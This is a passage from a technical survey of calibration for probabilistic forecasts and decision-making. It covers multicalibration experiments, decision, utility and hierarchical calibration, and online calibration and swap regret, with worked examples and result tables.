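Most of these algorithms go through the groups one by one, which is impractical for a very large collection. Okoroafor instead uses a learning program to find the group with the largest weighted error. This takes about d/ε³ cases, where d is the collection's VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity. Okoroafor also shows that for some collections, learning a multicalibrated forecaster is feasible, but even estimating the multicalibration error approximately is NP-hard. A regulator checking someone else's forecaster may therefore face a harder problem than its developer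 did.

### Tests on real models

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five data sets of tables, such as census and credit records. They also tested two collections of texts and two of images. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, and each data set had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, defined by attributes such as race, age and sex or, for some of the texts, by the words they contained. The main measure was a smoothed calibration error in the worst group. These are the results for MEPS, a survey of medical care, with the best settings for each algorithm:

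| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | 2023 algorithm | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

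The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved them by a statistically significant amount. The other three improved, but ordinary isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, achieved most of the gain for naive Bayes.

The original algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 per cent, for every model. This is probably because the best setting reserved all the training data for the corrections and left none for the model. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.9 per cent of the cases in MEPS are positive, so always answering "no" would be right 83.1 per cent of the time. The algorithm seems to have reached its low error here with forecasts that were not much more informative than the base rate.

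On texts and images, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error of neural networks in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue images. For a model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it further, to 0.032. These data sets were also larger, and corrections within groups need a lot of data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found corrections especially useful for models trained on incomplete or indirect labels, which are less calibrated before correction.

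Tax and colleagues report larger benefits from MCGrad, a method they developed at Meta. Users name the attributes that matter, and decision trees search for groups in which the forecasts are off. The trees also take the current forecast as an input, and the method repeats the search until the log loss on held-out data stops improving. On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of logistic regression, measured over a very large number of automatically generated groups, by an average of 56 per cent. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10 per cent and the original algorithm by 1 per cent. On small sets of groups named in advance, the reductions were 54 per cent for MCGrad, 16 per cent for isotonic regression and 36 per cent for the original algorithm.

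Logistic regression leaves a lot of room for improvement because it can use only the combinations of attributes that someone supplies. MCGrad also lowered the log loss by 10 per cent on average, so part of its benefit probably came from adding a more powerful model. This may explain much of the contrast with Hansen and colleagues, who found little to gain for neural networks on similar data.

Meta's production models are a harder test of MCGrad. In live experiments, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped correction to all forecasts. In a separate comparison of 120 models with and without MCGrad, log loss improved for 89 per cent of them, though the median improvement was only 1.4 per cent. The median ECE fell by 54 per cent. In a later round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26 per cent for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues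 examined some of the failures in the first round and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test cases from different populations. The production figures measure overall performance, so they do not show how much calibration improved within particular groups.

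## Which notion a decision-maker needs

Calibration is already hard to achieve with many outcomes, and requiring it within groups of inputs makes it harder. One way to make the task easier is to check only for errors that could change someone's decision. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, starting from the person who uses the forecast.

A decision-maker chooses among several actions, and ℓ(y, a) is the loss from action a if the outcome is y. Under a forecast p, the expected loss of action a is Σ p_y ℓ(y, a). The decision-maker takes the action with the lowest expected loss, written δ_ℓ(p). The rule of carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 per cent comes from such a calculation.

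Zhao and colleagues want two guarantees for the decision-maker:

- **No regret:** the rule δ_ℓ loses no more on average than the alternative rules it is compared with.
- **Accurate loss estimates:** the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the average loss incurred. This matters because outcomes often arrive late or never, as when a hospital loses touch with its patients.

Decision calibration provides both. For a chosen collection of losses, it requires

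E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ_m(f))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ_m(f))], for all losses ℓ and m in the collection that share the same actions.

Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is a simulated one, drawn from the forecast f. Anyone can calculate the left side without waiting for outcomes. Setting m equal to ℓ gives accurate loss estimates. The other pairs, in which someone with loss ℓ follows the rule that suits loss m, give no regret:

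real loss from one's own rule = simulated loss from it ≤ simulated loss from the other rule = real loss from the other rule.

The argument resembles the one for omniprediction, but the competing rules are only those that suit some loss in the collection, and they can use only the forecast, not other information about the case. The guarantees also hold only on average, so a hospital could rely on them when planning for all its patients but could not promise any one patient a low expected loss.

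### Three notions and the people they serve

Zhao and colleagues prove that three familiar notions are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular collection of losses.

| Notion | Actions | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | name an outcome, or abstain | 0 if right, 1 if wrong, b for abstaining, for every b from 0 to 1 |
| Classwise calibration | accept or reject one given outcome, or abstain | 1 for abstaining, any larger amounts for a false acceptance and a false rejection |
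| Full-distribution calibration | any | any |

For confidence calibration, the decision-maker names the top answer c if its confidence h is above 1 − b, and abstains otherwise. Abstaining costs b whatever happens, so the simulated and real losses can differ only when the decision-maker guesses. They agree on average exactly when

E[(1{Y = c} − h) · 1{h > 1 − b}] = 0,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Confidence calibration makes this true for every b, because the error averages zero at each confidence. Conversely, suppose the equation holds for every b. Subtracting the equation for one threshold from the equation for a slightly lower one shows that the error averages zero in every narrow range of confidence, and this is confidence calibration.

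The proof for classwise calibration uses two thresholds. If a doctor loses 5 by wrongly diagnosing pneumonia, 10 by wrongly ruling it out and 1 by ordering a test, the best rule is to diagnose it above 80 per cent, rule it out below 10 per cent and order the test in between. Varying the losses moves both thresholds, and the simulated and real losses agree for every choice of losses only if, at every stated probability, pneumonia occurs as often as stated.

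For the full distribution, the proof uses a decision whose action is a list of probabilities and whose loss is the log loss. Because the log loss is proper, the best action is to report the forecast vector unchanged. The action therefore identifies the whole vector, and the other losses in the collection can depend on it in any way. The simulated and real averages of these losses all agree only if, for every forecast vector, outcomes occur at the forecast frequencies.

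### What "no regret" leaves out

The program that names two diseases with confidence 0.6, and is right 20 per cent of the time about one and always about the other, shows that the first row of the table gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 0.5. The program's confidence of 0.6 is above the threshold of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the doctor always accepts its answer, whichever disease it names.

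| Rule | Loss when told "disease 1" | Loss when told "disease 2" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Abstain on disease 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The doctor expects to lose 0.4 and does lose 0.4, so the loss estimate is accurate. The doctor also has no regret as defined, because every competing rule compares the confidence with a threshold. The confidence never varies, so each of those rules either always guesses or always abstains. But a rule that also uses the named disease would lose only 0.25. If all the misdiagnosed patients had the same third disease, naming that disease instead would reduce the loss to 0.1.

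With top-label calibration, giving the top answer would lose exactly 1 − h on average, given that answer and its confidence h. Someone who uses only the answer and its confidence to decide whether to give it or abstain could therefore not do better than the threshold rule.

A doctor who knows only that the program is confidence calibrated can't tell which disease's predictions to distrust. If the program were always right about disease 1 and right 20 per cent of the time about disease 2, abstaining on disease 1 would lose 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Always guessing would lose 0.4, whichever disease the program was worse at.

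Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, turn this into a general defence of following the forecast. They look for the decision rule with the lowest worst-case loss over all the situations that a calibration guarantee allows. Under decision calibration for the user's own loss, that rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. The guarantee allows for the forecasts being entirely correct, and in that situation no rule does better than following them. Following them has the same expected loss in every other allowed situation, so no rule can have a better worst case.

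With a weaker guarantee, a client who wants to minimise the worst-case loss may need to be more cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 20 per cent chance on half of all days and an 80 per cent chance on the other half, and the client knows only that it rains on half the days overall. With the umbrella losses from before, 1 for carrying it on a dry day and 3 for getting wet, a client who trusts the forecasts carries it only on the 80 per cent days and expects to lose 0.4 a day. But if it rained on exactly the days with a 20 per cent forecast, the loss would be ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 a day. A client who always carries the umbrella loses 0.5 a day whichever days are rainy, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

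Kiyani and colleagues show that the cautious rule always amounts to acting on an altered forecast, which in this example is 50 per cent every day. They tested such a rule with a small neural network on two regression data sets, relying on a weak guarantee that follows automatically from training for squared error. The cautious rule did better than trusting the forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved the guarantee, and only slightly worse when the data did not shift.

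This reasoning suits someone who has no record of outcomes. A clinic that had followed up even a hundred patients given the diagnosis "disease 1" would notice that most of them did not have it.

### A limited number of actions

Full calibration is demanding partly because it covers decisions with an unlimited number of possible actions. Most people choose among only a few actions, so Zhao and colleagues consider all loss functions with K actions.

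An expected loss is a weighted sum of the stated probabilities. Any choice among K actions therefore divides the set of possible forecast vectors into at most K regions with flat boundaries, one for each action. Within a region the action is the same, so the difference between the simulated and the real loss depends only on the average forecast and the average outcome there. Decision calibration up to a tolerance ε amounts to

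Σ_a ‖E[(Y − f) · 1{f is in region a}]‖ ≤ ε, for every division into K such regions.

Here Y is a vector with 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others, and ‖…‖ is Euclidean length. The simulated and real losses then differ by at most ε times the size of the loss function.

This takes fewer cases to test because each region pools many different vectors. With N cases, L outcomes and K actions, the sampling error is at most of order K^(3/2) L / √N for all divisions at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping this bound constant takes four times as many cases if the number of outcomes doubles and eight times as many if the number of actions doubles. For full calibration, one more outcome can double the number of cases needed.

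The saving depends on the tolerance ε being positive. If ε were zero, a forecaster with a finite list of vectors would need full calibration even for a choice between two actions. A flat boundary can separate at least one vector from all the others, so the outcomes after that vector must match it exactly. The same argument then applies to the remaining vectors. With a positive tolerance, errors scattered over a very large number of vectors can average out within every region. In the proof that full calibration is hard to test, each of the forecaster's vectors is always followed by one particular outcome, and that forecaster would nearly pass.

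For a single decision-maker, decision calibration is almost as good as full calibration. Zhao and colleagues replace each forecast with the average forecast over all cases where this person would take the same action. The actions don't change, and the new forecaster, which uses at most K vectors, is fully calibrated if the original was exactly decision calibrated. But the averaging removes differences between cases that lead to the same action, so a rule that treated those cases differently could still do better.

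The program with the two diseases would fail this test. A flat boundary separates the forecasts that name disease 1 from those that name disease 2, and on one side of it the stated probability is 60 per cent while the actual frequency is 20 per cent.

### Repairing the forecasts region by region

The recalibration algorithm resembles the one for multicalibration, with regions of forecast vectors in place of groups of people:

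1. Find the division into K regions with the largest total error.
2. In each region, calculate the average difference between outcomes and forecasts.
3. Add that difference to every forecast in the region, and adjust the result if it is not a valid list of probabilities.
4. Repeat until no division has a total error above ε.

The cat-and-dog forecasts, in which the probability of each animal was calibrated separately but the probability of "cat or dog" was not, need only one round. Suppose someone sorting the pictures can write "cat or dog", write "neither" or ask a colleague. The penalty is 3 for asking, 10 for a wrong "cat or dog" and 6 for a wrong "neither". The best rule is to write "neither" if the stated chance of "cat or dog" is below 0.5, write "cat or dog" if it is above 0.7 and ask in between.

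| Forecast | "Cat or dog", stated | Action | Correction (cat, dog, bird, fish) | "Cat or dog", corrected | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | neither | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | ask |
| B | 0.8 | cat or dog | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.0 | cat or dog |
| C and D | 0.6 | ask | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | neither |

No division into three regions has a larger total error than this one. The correction makes all sixteen probabilities exactly right. It lowers the sorter's expected loss per picture from 2.6 to 1.95 and its actual loss from 2.4 to 1.95.

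The algorithm takes more rounds on real data, but the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε². This is because, apart from sampling error, each correction still lowers the squared error of the forecasts.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs in seven categories, using a network that was about 90 per cent accurate. In their main illustration, a hospital decides whether to treat, and failing to treat a malignant lesion carries a very large loss. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but afterwards the two almost matched.

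Another experiment used 500 randomly drawn loss functions, each with three actions. Starting from temperature-scaled forecasts, about five rounds of corrections reduced both the average and the worst gap between expected and actual loss more than Dirichlet scaling did. The actual losses fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. With five actions, the corrections began to overfit sooner.

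The experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The method still reduced the gaps with all thousand classes, but by less and after more rounds. Dirichlet scaling worked with ten classes but failed badly with a thousand. These results concern older image classifiers, and random losses imitate real ones poorly. In a hospital, similar diseases usually have similar losses, so errors may add up or cancel differently than they do with random losses.

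### The search is hard

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) argues, for yes-or-no outcomes, that an approximate notion of calibration is useful if one can estimate it efficiently and it preserves some form of the two guarantees. Decision calibration preserves them, but it may not be efficient. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the theorem of Zhao and colleagues limits the number of cases but not the computing time.

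The algorithm's first step, finding the worst division, is the difficult one. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even with two actions, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, under the same kind of assumption about random logic puzzles as before. As with the abrupt bets on events, a fast search would also find the plane that best separates points labeled plus from points labeled minus when some labels are wrong, a problem known as learning halfspaces with noisy labels.

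They convert that problem into a forecasting problem by turning each point into a forecast vector. Outcome 1 occurs more often than forecast after the points marked plus, and outcome 2 occurs more often than forecast after the points marked minus. A two-action decision whose actual loss differs from the loss computed from the forecasts corresponds to a boundary that separates the marks better than chance, so finding the decision would mean finding the boundary.

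This is a worst-case result, and real forecasts may be easier to search. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones and optimize them with gradient methods, which found useful corrections in both of their experiments. But these methods are not guaranteed to find the worst division, so the forecasts may not be decision calibrated even if the search stops finding errors.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also makes the decision-maker's choice gradual. In its model, people take each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × expected loss). With β = 10 and expected losses of 0.4 and 0.5, they take the better action about 73 per cent of the time. The number of cases needed then depends only on the number of actions and the tolerance, even if there are infinitely many outcomes. If people instead always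 take the best-looking action, the number needed for a test grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features that describe the outcome. Even with gradual choices, the paper's running-time guarantee assumes a subroutine that can carry out the search.

No search is needed if the losses are few and known. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, check one region for each action under each loss, so three losses with four actions each require only twelve checks. They also warn that two decision-calibrated models can recommend different actions for the same person. The base-rate weather forecaster and the one who watches air pressure differ in this way on every high-pressure day, when only the base-rate forecaster's client carries an umbrella.

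Making the two models agree on probabilities is not enough to settle such conflicts. In an example from Du and colleagues, a patient should not be treated, and only one of two models advises against treatment. Reconciling the models gives them a shared probability above the treatment threshold, so both wrongly recommend treatment. Du and colleagues propose a procedure that corrects the forecasts for the known losses and the disagreements together.

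### Calibrating a known utility

Hegazy and colleagues give up the promise of good decisions and keep a stronger version of the promise of accurate estimates. Let u(f, y) be the utility that someone obtains from acting on forecast f when the outcome is y, on a scale from −1 to 1. The predicted utility is v(f) = Σ f_k u(f, k). The utility calibration error is

max over intervals I of | E[(u(f, Y) − v(f)) · 1{v(f) is in I}] |.

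Taking the worst interval prevents errors at high and low predicted utilities from cancelling out. In the bet on the six forecasts, the bettor's overall shortfall is 0.033 per forecast. The shortfall is 0.067 over the interval of predicted profits from 0.05 to 0.15, which contains the two losing bets.

If the error is small, someone who acts only when the predicted utility exceeds a threshold has little to gain from readjusting the predictions, because no adjustment that preserves their order can reduce the loss from these decisions by more than twice the error. The average distance between the predicted utility and a perfectly calibrated prediction of it is also at most √(8 × error) + error. This bound is weak in practice, since an error of 0.02 only guarantees an average distance of at most 0.42.

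For the doctor with the two-disease program, the predicted utility is always −0.4 and the average utility is also −0.4, so the utility calibration error is zero even though a better rule exists. Hegazy and colleagues accept this consequence. They want people to be able to recognise when their prospects are poor, without being misled by optimistic forecasts.

In return, the test is easy to run for one utility. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n for n cases, however many outcomes there are, and the computation is mostly sorting the cases. For a large family of utilities, finding the one with the largest error can be as hard as before. But for utilities that depend on the outcome alone or on its rank in the forecast, the number of cases needed to estimate the error of any utility someone might name grows only about linearly with the number of outcomes. Hegazy and colleagues therefore draw utilities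 at random and report the distribution of their errors.

The table compares several repairs of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, on ImageNet. Its last column gives the worst error over two finite families of utilities, one for accepting single classes and one for finding the right class among the top K.

| Repair | Brier score | Confidence ECE | Utility calibration error |
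|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet scaling | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Correction for these utilities | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Although the last method directly targets the errors in the final column, it beat Dirichlet scaling there only narrowly. Isotonic regression had the lowest classwise error, but its Brier score was slightly worse than with no correction.

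In the tests with 1,500 random utilities from each family, vector scaling did best when the utility depended on the rank of the true class, but worst of all the recalibration methods when each class had a fixed payoff. This reversal matters to anyone choosing a method for a particular use, and a single ranking of the methods would not have shown it.

### Errors that cancel between branches

Outcomes often form a tree, with broad groups that divide into narrower ones. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) shows that, for such a tree, the difference between actual and predicted utility equals the sum of one contribution from each branching point. Utility calibration checks only this sum, so it can miss contributions with opposite signs that cancel.

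Suppose each patient has either an infection, which is early or late, or another disease, which is type X or type Y. A treatment has a benefit of 1 for an early infection, 0.2 for type X and 0 otherwise. All these patients receive the same forecast.

| | Early infection | Late infection | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stated | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| True frequency | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

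The predicted benefit is 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.25, and the actual average is 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. For this treatment, the forecast appears to be perfect. Going through the tree one branching point at a time reveals two errors:

- The forecast gives infections a probability of 0.3, but their frequency is 0.5. According to the forecast, the treatment is worth 0.6 on average for an infection and 0.1 for another disease. Correcting the share of infections would change the estimate from 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so the contribution is +0.1.
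- The forecast puts 60 per cent of infections in the early stage, but only 40 per cent are. Since half the patients have an infection, the contribution is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1.
- Types X and Y are equally common, as stated, so the contribution is 0.

A doctor who decides on the treatment immediately loses nothing from these errors. But if a test first confirms an infection, the forecast implies an average benefit of 0.6, when the true average is 0.4. The errors also matter to anyone repairing the program, because the total of zero doesn't show that two of its branches are wrong.

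Hierarchical utility calibration takes the largest contribution of any single branching point, using the same utility and intervals of predicted utility. Branching points that don't affect the utility contribute nothing. The ordinary error is at most the hierarchical error multiplied by the number of relevant branching points. The repair method, HUC-Boost, changes the probabilities at one branching point at a time and keeps the proportions within each branch unchanged. In theory, with unlimited data, each change lowers the log loss.

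Futami and colleagues first tried this on simulated patients with eight possible outcomes and three treatment decisions. As they added calibration data, HUC-Boost and the method of Hegazy and colleagues reduced the ordinary utility error about equally, but only HUC-Boost reduced the hierarchical error.

HUC-Boost substantially reduced the hierarchical error of the original forecasts on records of seriously ill hospital patients, with five outcomes, and on photographs of 30 species arranged by biological classification. Applying temperature or vector scaling first left fewer branches to correct, and HUC-Boost then lowered the average hierarchical error further. The formal guarantee for measuring that error is much weaker than these results because it allows a sampling error of more than 16/√n, which is 0.16 even with 10,000 cases.

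### Choosing a notion

If the uses are known in advance, the forecasts need to be checked only for those uses. For each decision, the check is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome among the cases that lead to each action. This takes little data and no search, and if the averages match, Kiyani and colleagues' result justifies following the forecasts. If the decision-maker can also see something the forecast leaves out, such as the patient's hospital, the comparison has to be made separately for each hospital. If the decision-maker may stop partway down a tree of outcomes, as the doctor with the test does, each relevant branching point needs its own check.

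Sometimes only the kind of decision is known. A service that withholds doubtful answers needs calibrated confidence, preferably checked separately for each answer, as the example of the two diseases shows. Someone who screens for one disease at a time needs classwise calibration, and someone who asks about groups of diseases needs event calibration or its smoothed version. Decision calibration fits best when there are only a few possible actions and their losses are unknown, although the available search methods can find errors without ruling them out. A developer can also test losses drawn at random, as long as they resemble users' actual losses. Good results for most of the drawn losses do not rule out large errors for a few.

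When the uses are unknown, only full calibration covers every user. It may be realistic with three outcomes and plenty of data, but not with a hundred outcomes. A developer can still publish a proper score and the results for the decisions that were checked. Users who record outcomes can then test the forecasts against their own utility. With 10,000 recorded cases, the sampling error of that test is about 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, whether the program distinguishes seven diseases or a thousand.

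## Forecasts made in sequence for unknown users

A test on recorded cases is a guide to later ones only if both come from the same population. Nothing guarantees this for weather, prices or an opponent's moves in a game. Dawid addressed this situation in 1982. In his setup, a forecaster who knows all earlier forecasts and outcomes states each evening the chance of rain the next day. A checker picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only what was known the evening before, such as "forecast near 30 per cent" or "it rained the day before". The forecaster passes if the share of rainy days in the test set approaches the average forecast as the set grows.

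Dawid proved that a forecaster who takes every probability from one consistent model must be certain, under that model, of passing every such calibration test. He saw this as a problem for the theory, because no realistic forecaster is that confident. If it rains on only 20 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster cannot correct the next forecast without contradicting the model.

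Whether forecasts pass a calibration check can depend on which days are checked. One of Dawid's forecasters gives the probability of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the share of rainy days settles at one half, so do the forecasts, and they pass the ordinary check over all days. But if rainy days come in runs, it rains on more than half of the days that follow a rainy one, and a check on only those days shows that the forecasts are too low.

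### Calibrated against any sequence

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no deterministic forecasting model is calibrated on every possible sequence. An opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can escape this trap. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the full history, but not the result of tonight's random draw. The forecaster can make the calibration error as small as desired, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

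Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game with a fixed number of days, T. It first assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and therefore the chance of rain each day. The forecaster rounds this chance to one of N evenly spaced values, which for N = 10 are 5, 15, …, 95 per cent. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N), and random variation adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. With N = 10 and 1,000 days, each bound is 0.05, so the expected error is at most 0.1. In general, N³ days are enough to keep the expected error to at most 1/N.

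So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, when this is true in a finite game where both sides may randomise, a single strategy does equally well against all of the opponent's strategies. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the opponent.

This argument shows that the strategy exists but not how to find it. Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) summarises their proof, which constructs one. For every pair of forecasts, the forecaster keeps a running total of how much replacing the first with the second would have reduced the squared error. Suppose there are only two forecasts, and replacing 45 with 55 per cent would have reduced the error by 3, while the reverse would have reduced it by 1. The forecaster then states 45 per cent with probability ¼ and 55 per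 cent with probability ¾. Because ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1, the expected changes in the two totals, weighted by their current size, cancel whether it rains or not. The totals therefore grow no faster than √T, so the possible reduction per day shrinks towards zero. The forecasts are then nearly calibrated, because the best replacement for any forecast is the observed frequency of rain on the days it was used.

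A forecaster who knows nothing about meteorology can follow this recipe, so passing a calibration test is no evidence of expertise.

### Regret and swaps

Regret compares a user's losses with what some simple change of behaviour would have achieved. If a_t is the action on day t and y_t the outcome,

swap regret = max over π of Σ_t [ℓ(y_t, a_t) − ℓ(y_t, π(a_t))],

where π names a replacement for each action. External regret is the same, except that π must replace every action with the same one.

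Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster says 30 per cent before each dry day and 70 per cent before each wet one. A client has three options:

| Option | Loss if dry | Loss if wet | Expected loss at 30% | Expected loss at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Folding umbrella | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Large umbrella | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The client takes the folding umbrella on dry days and the large one on wet days and loses 2 a day. The best single option, always taking the large umbrella, loses 2.5 a day, so the client has no external regret. But replacing "folding umbrella" with "no umbrella" throughout would have cut the loss to 1 a day, so the swap regret is 1 a day.

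Full calibration rules this out. Take all the days on which a user chose action a, and let n_p be the number of those days with forecast vector p, out of N_a in total. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes after p have frequencies p, so

outcome frequencies on the days with action a = Σ_p (n_p / N_a) p.

This is an average of vectors for which a is the best action. Those vectors form a convex region, so their average also lies in it, and a is the best single action for those days. For example, the folding umbrella is best when the chance of rain is between 25 and 33 per cent. If calibrated forecasts fall in that range, so does the frequency of rain on those days. The miscalibrated forecaster's client used the folding umbrella on days when it never rained.

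*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two outcomes and utilities between −1 and 1, the total swap regret is at most four times the total calibration error. It also shows the converse by considering a user who states a probability and whose loss is its squared error. That user's swap regret equals the squared calibration error. Forecasts are therefore calibrated exactly when no user has swap regret.

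Foster and Vohra used the result to study games. If two players each make calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and choose their best responses to those forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator could recommend a move to each player, and neither would gain by playing a different one.

### The step that fails for top answers

The argument requires the outcome frequencies on days with forecast p to equal the whole vector p. Top-label calibration guarantees this only for the largest entry. The earlier forecaster always says (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for dry, rain and snow when the frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose a traveller has room for either an umbrella or snow boots, and gains 1 if the choice suits the weather. The forecast gives rain a higher probability than snow, so the traveller packs the umbrella every day, although boots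 are better under the observed frequencies. After 1,000 days the umbrella has helped about 100 times, and boots would have helped about 300 times. The traveller's regret is therefore about 200, and it grows in proportion to the number of days.

Calibrating each outcome separately as well does not repair the step. Kleinberg and colleagues give this example with three outcomes, in which a user chooses between H, which pays 3, 6 or 5 depending on the outcome, and L, which pays 5, 3 or 0:

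| Forecast | Share of days | Outcome | Expected from H | Expected from L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 2/9 | 1 | 3.67 | 3.33 | H |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/9 | 1 | 4.33 | 1.67 | H |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/9 | 2 | 5.00 | 3.67 | H |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/9 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.33 | L |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2/9 | 3 | 5.33 | 1.00 | H |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 3 | 5.67 | 2.00 | H |

The forecasts are calibrated for each outcome, and each top answer is right two thirds of the time, matching its stated probability. But the user chooses L only when outcome 2 follows, and L then yields 3 instead of 6. The user averages 4.33, while someone who ignored the forecasts and always chose H would average 4.67, so even external regret grows without limit.

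### The price of more outcomes

The early methods choose from a grid of forecast vectors. Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, extend the existence proof to any finite number of outcomes. They note that a grid with spacing ε over L outcomes has about (1/ε)^(L−1) points. The forecaster has to use each point often enough for chance errors to average out, so these methods need about (1/ε)^(L+1) rounds to bring the average error, summed over outcomes, down to ε. At ε = 0.1, that is a thousand rounds for two outcomes and a hundred billion for ten.

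Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a method that needs about L^(1/ε²) rounds. For a fixed ε, this is a power of L, whereas some researchers had conjectured that the number of rounds must grow exponentially with L. The method runs about log(L)/ε² simple forecasters side by side. Each uses the outcome frequencies over a recent window as its forecast, with windows ranging from very short to very long. In each round, the method picks one of these forecasters at random.

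Suppose the weather is dry for a year, then rainy for a year, then snowy for a year. A forecaster who averages over the whole period is badly wrong after each change, but one who uses only the past week is almost always right. In general, if frequencies from past stretches predict the next stretch poorly, the stretches must differ, and each is then more predictable than the whole. Peng measures unpredictability by entropy, which lies between zero and log L. Therefore, only a limited number of window lengths can do badly, and the average over all of them is good.

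Peng's result is consistent with the exponential bound on testing full calibration in a fixed population. The bound applies to forecasts chosen by someone else, while Peng's forecaster chooses which vectors to use and can repeat them.

The gain depends heavily on the accuracy required. These figures drop all constants and logarithmic factors, even those in exponents, so they show only how the two formulas behave:

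| Outcomes | Grid methods, ε = 0.5 | Peng, ε = 0.5 | Grid methods, ε = 0.1 | Peng, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰¹ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰⁰¹ | 10³⁰⁰ |

At an error of 0.1, none of these numbers is useful in practice. Peng proved that no method can keep the number of rounds polynomial in both L and 1/ε. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) strengthened this result in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, showing that with many outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

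Fishelson and colleagues also showed that nearly the same method works for other measures of error. If error is measured as the Euclidean distance between the forecast and the observed frequencies, the number of rounds needed does not depend on the number of outcomes. But this distance can be small even when errors on many outcomes add up to a large total. A forecast that is off by 0.001 on each of a thousand outcomes has a total error of 1 but a Euclidean error of about 0.03.

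### Low regret without full calibration

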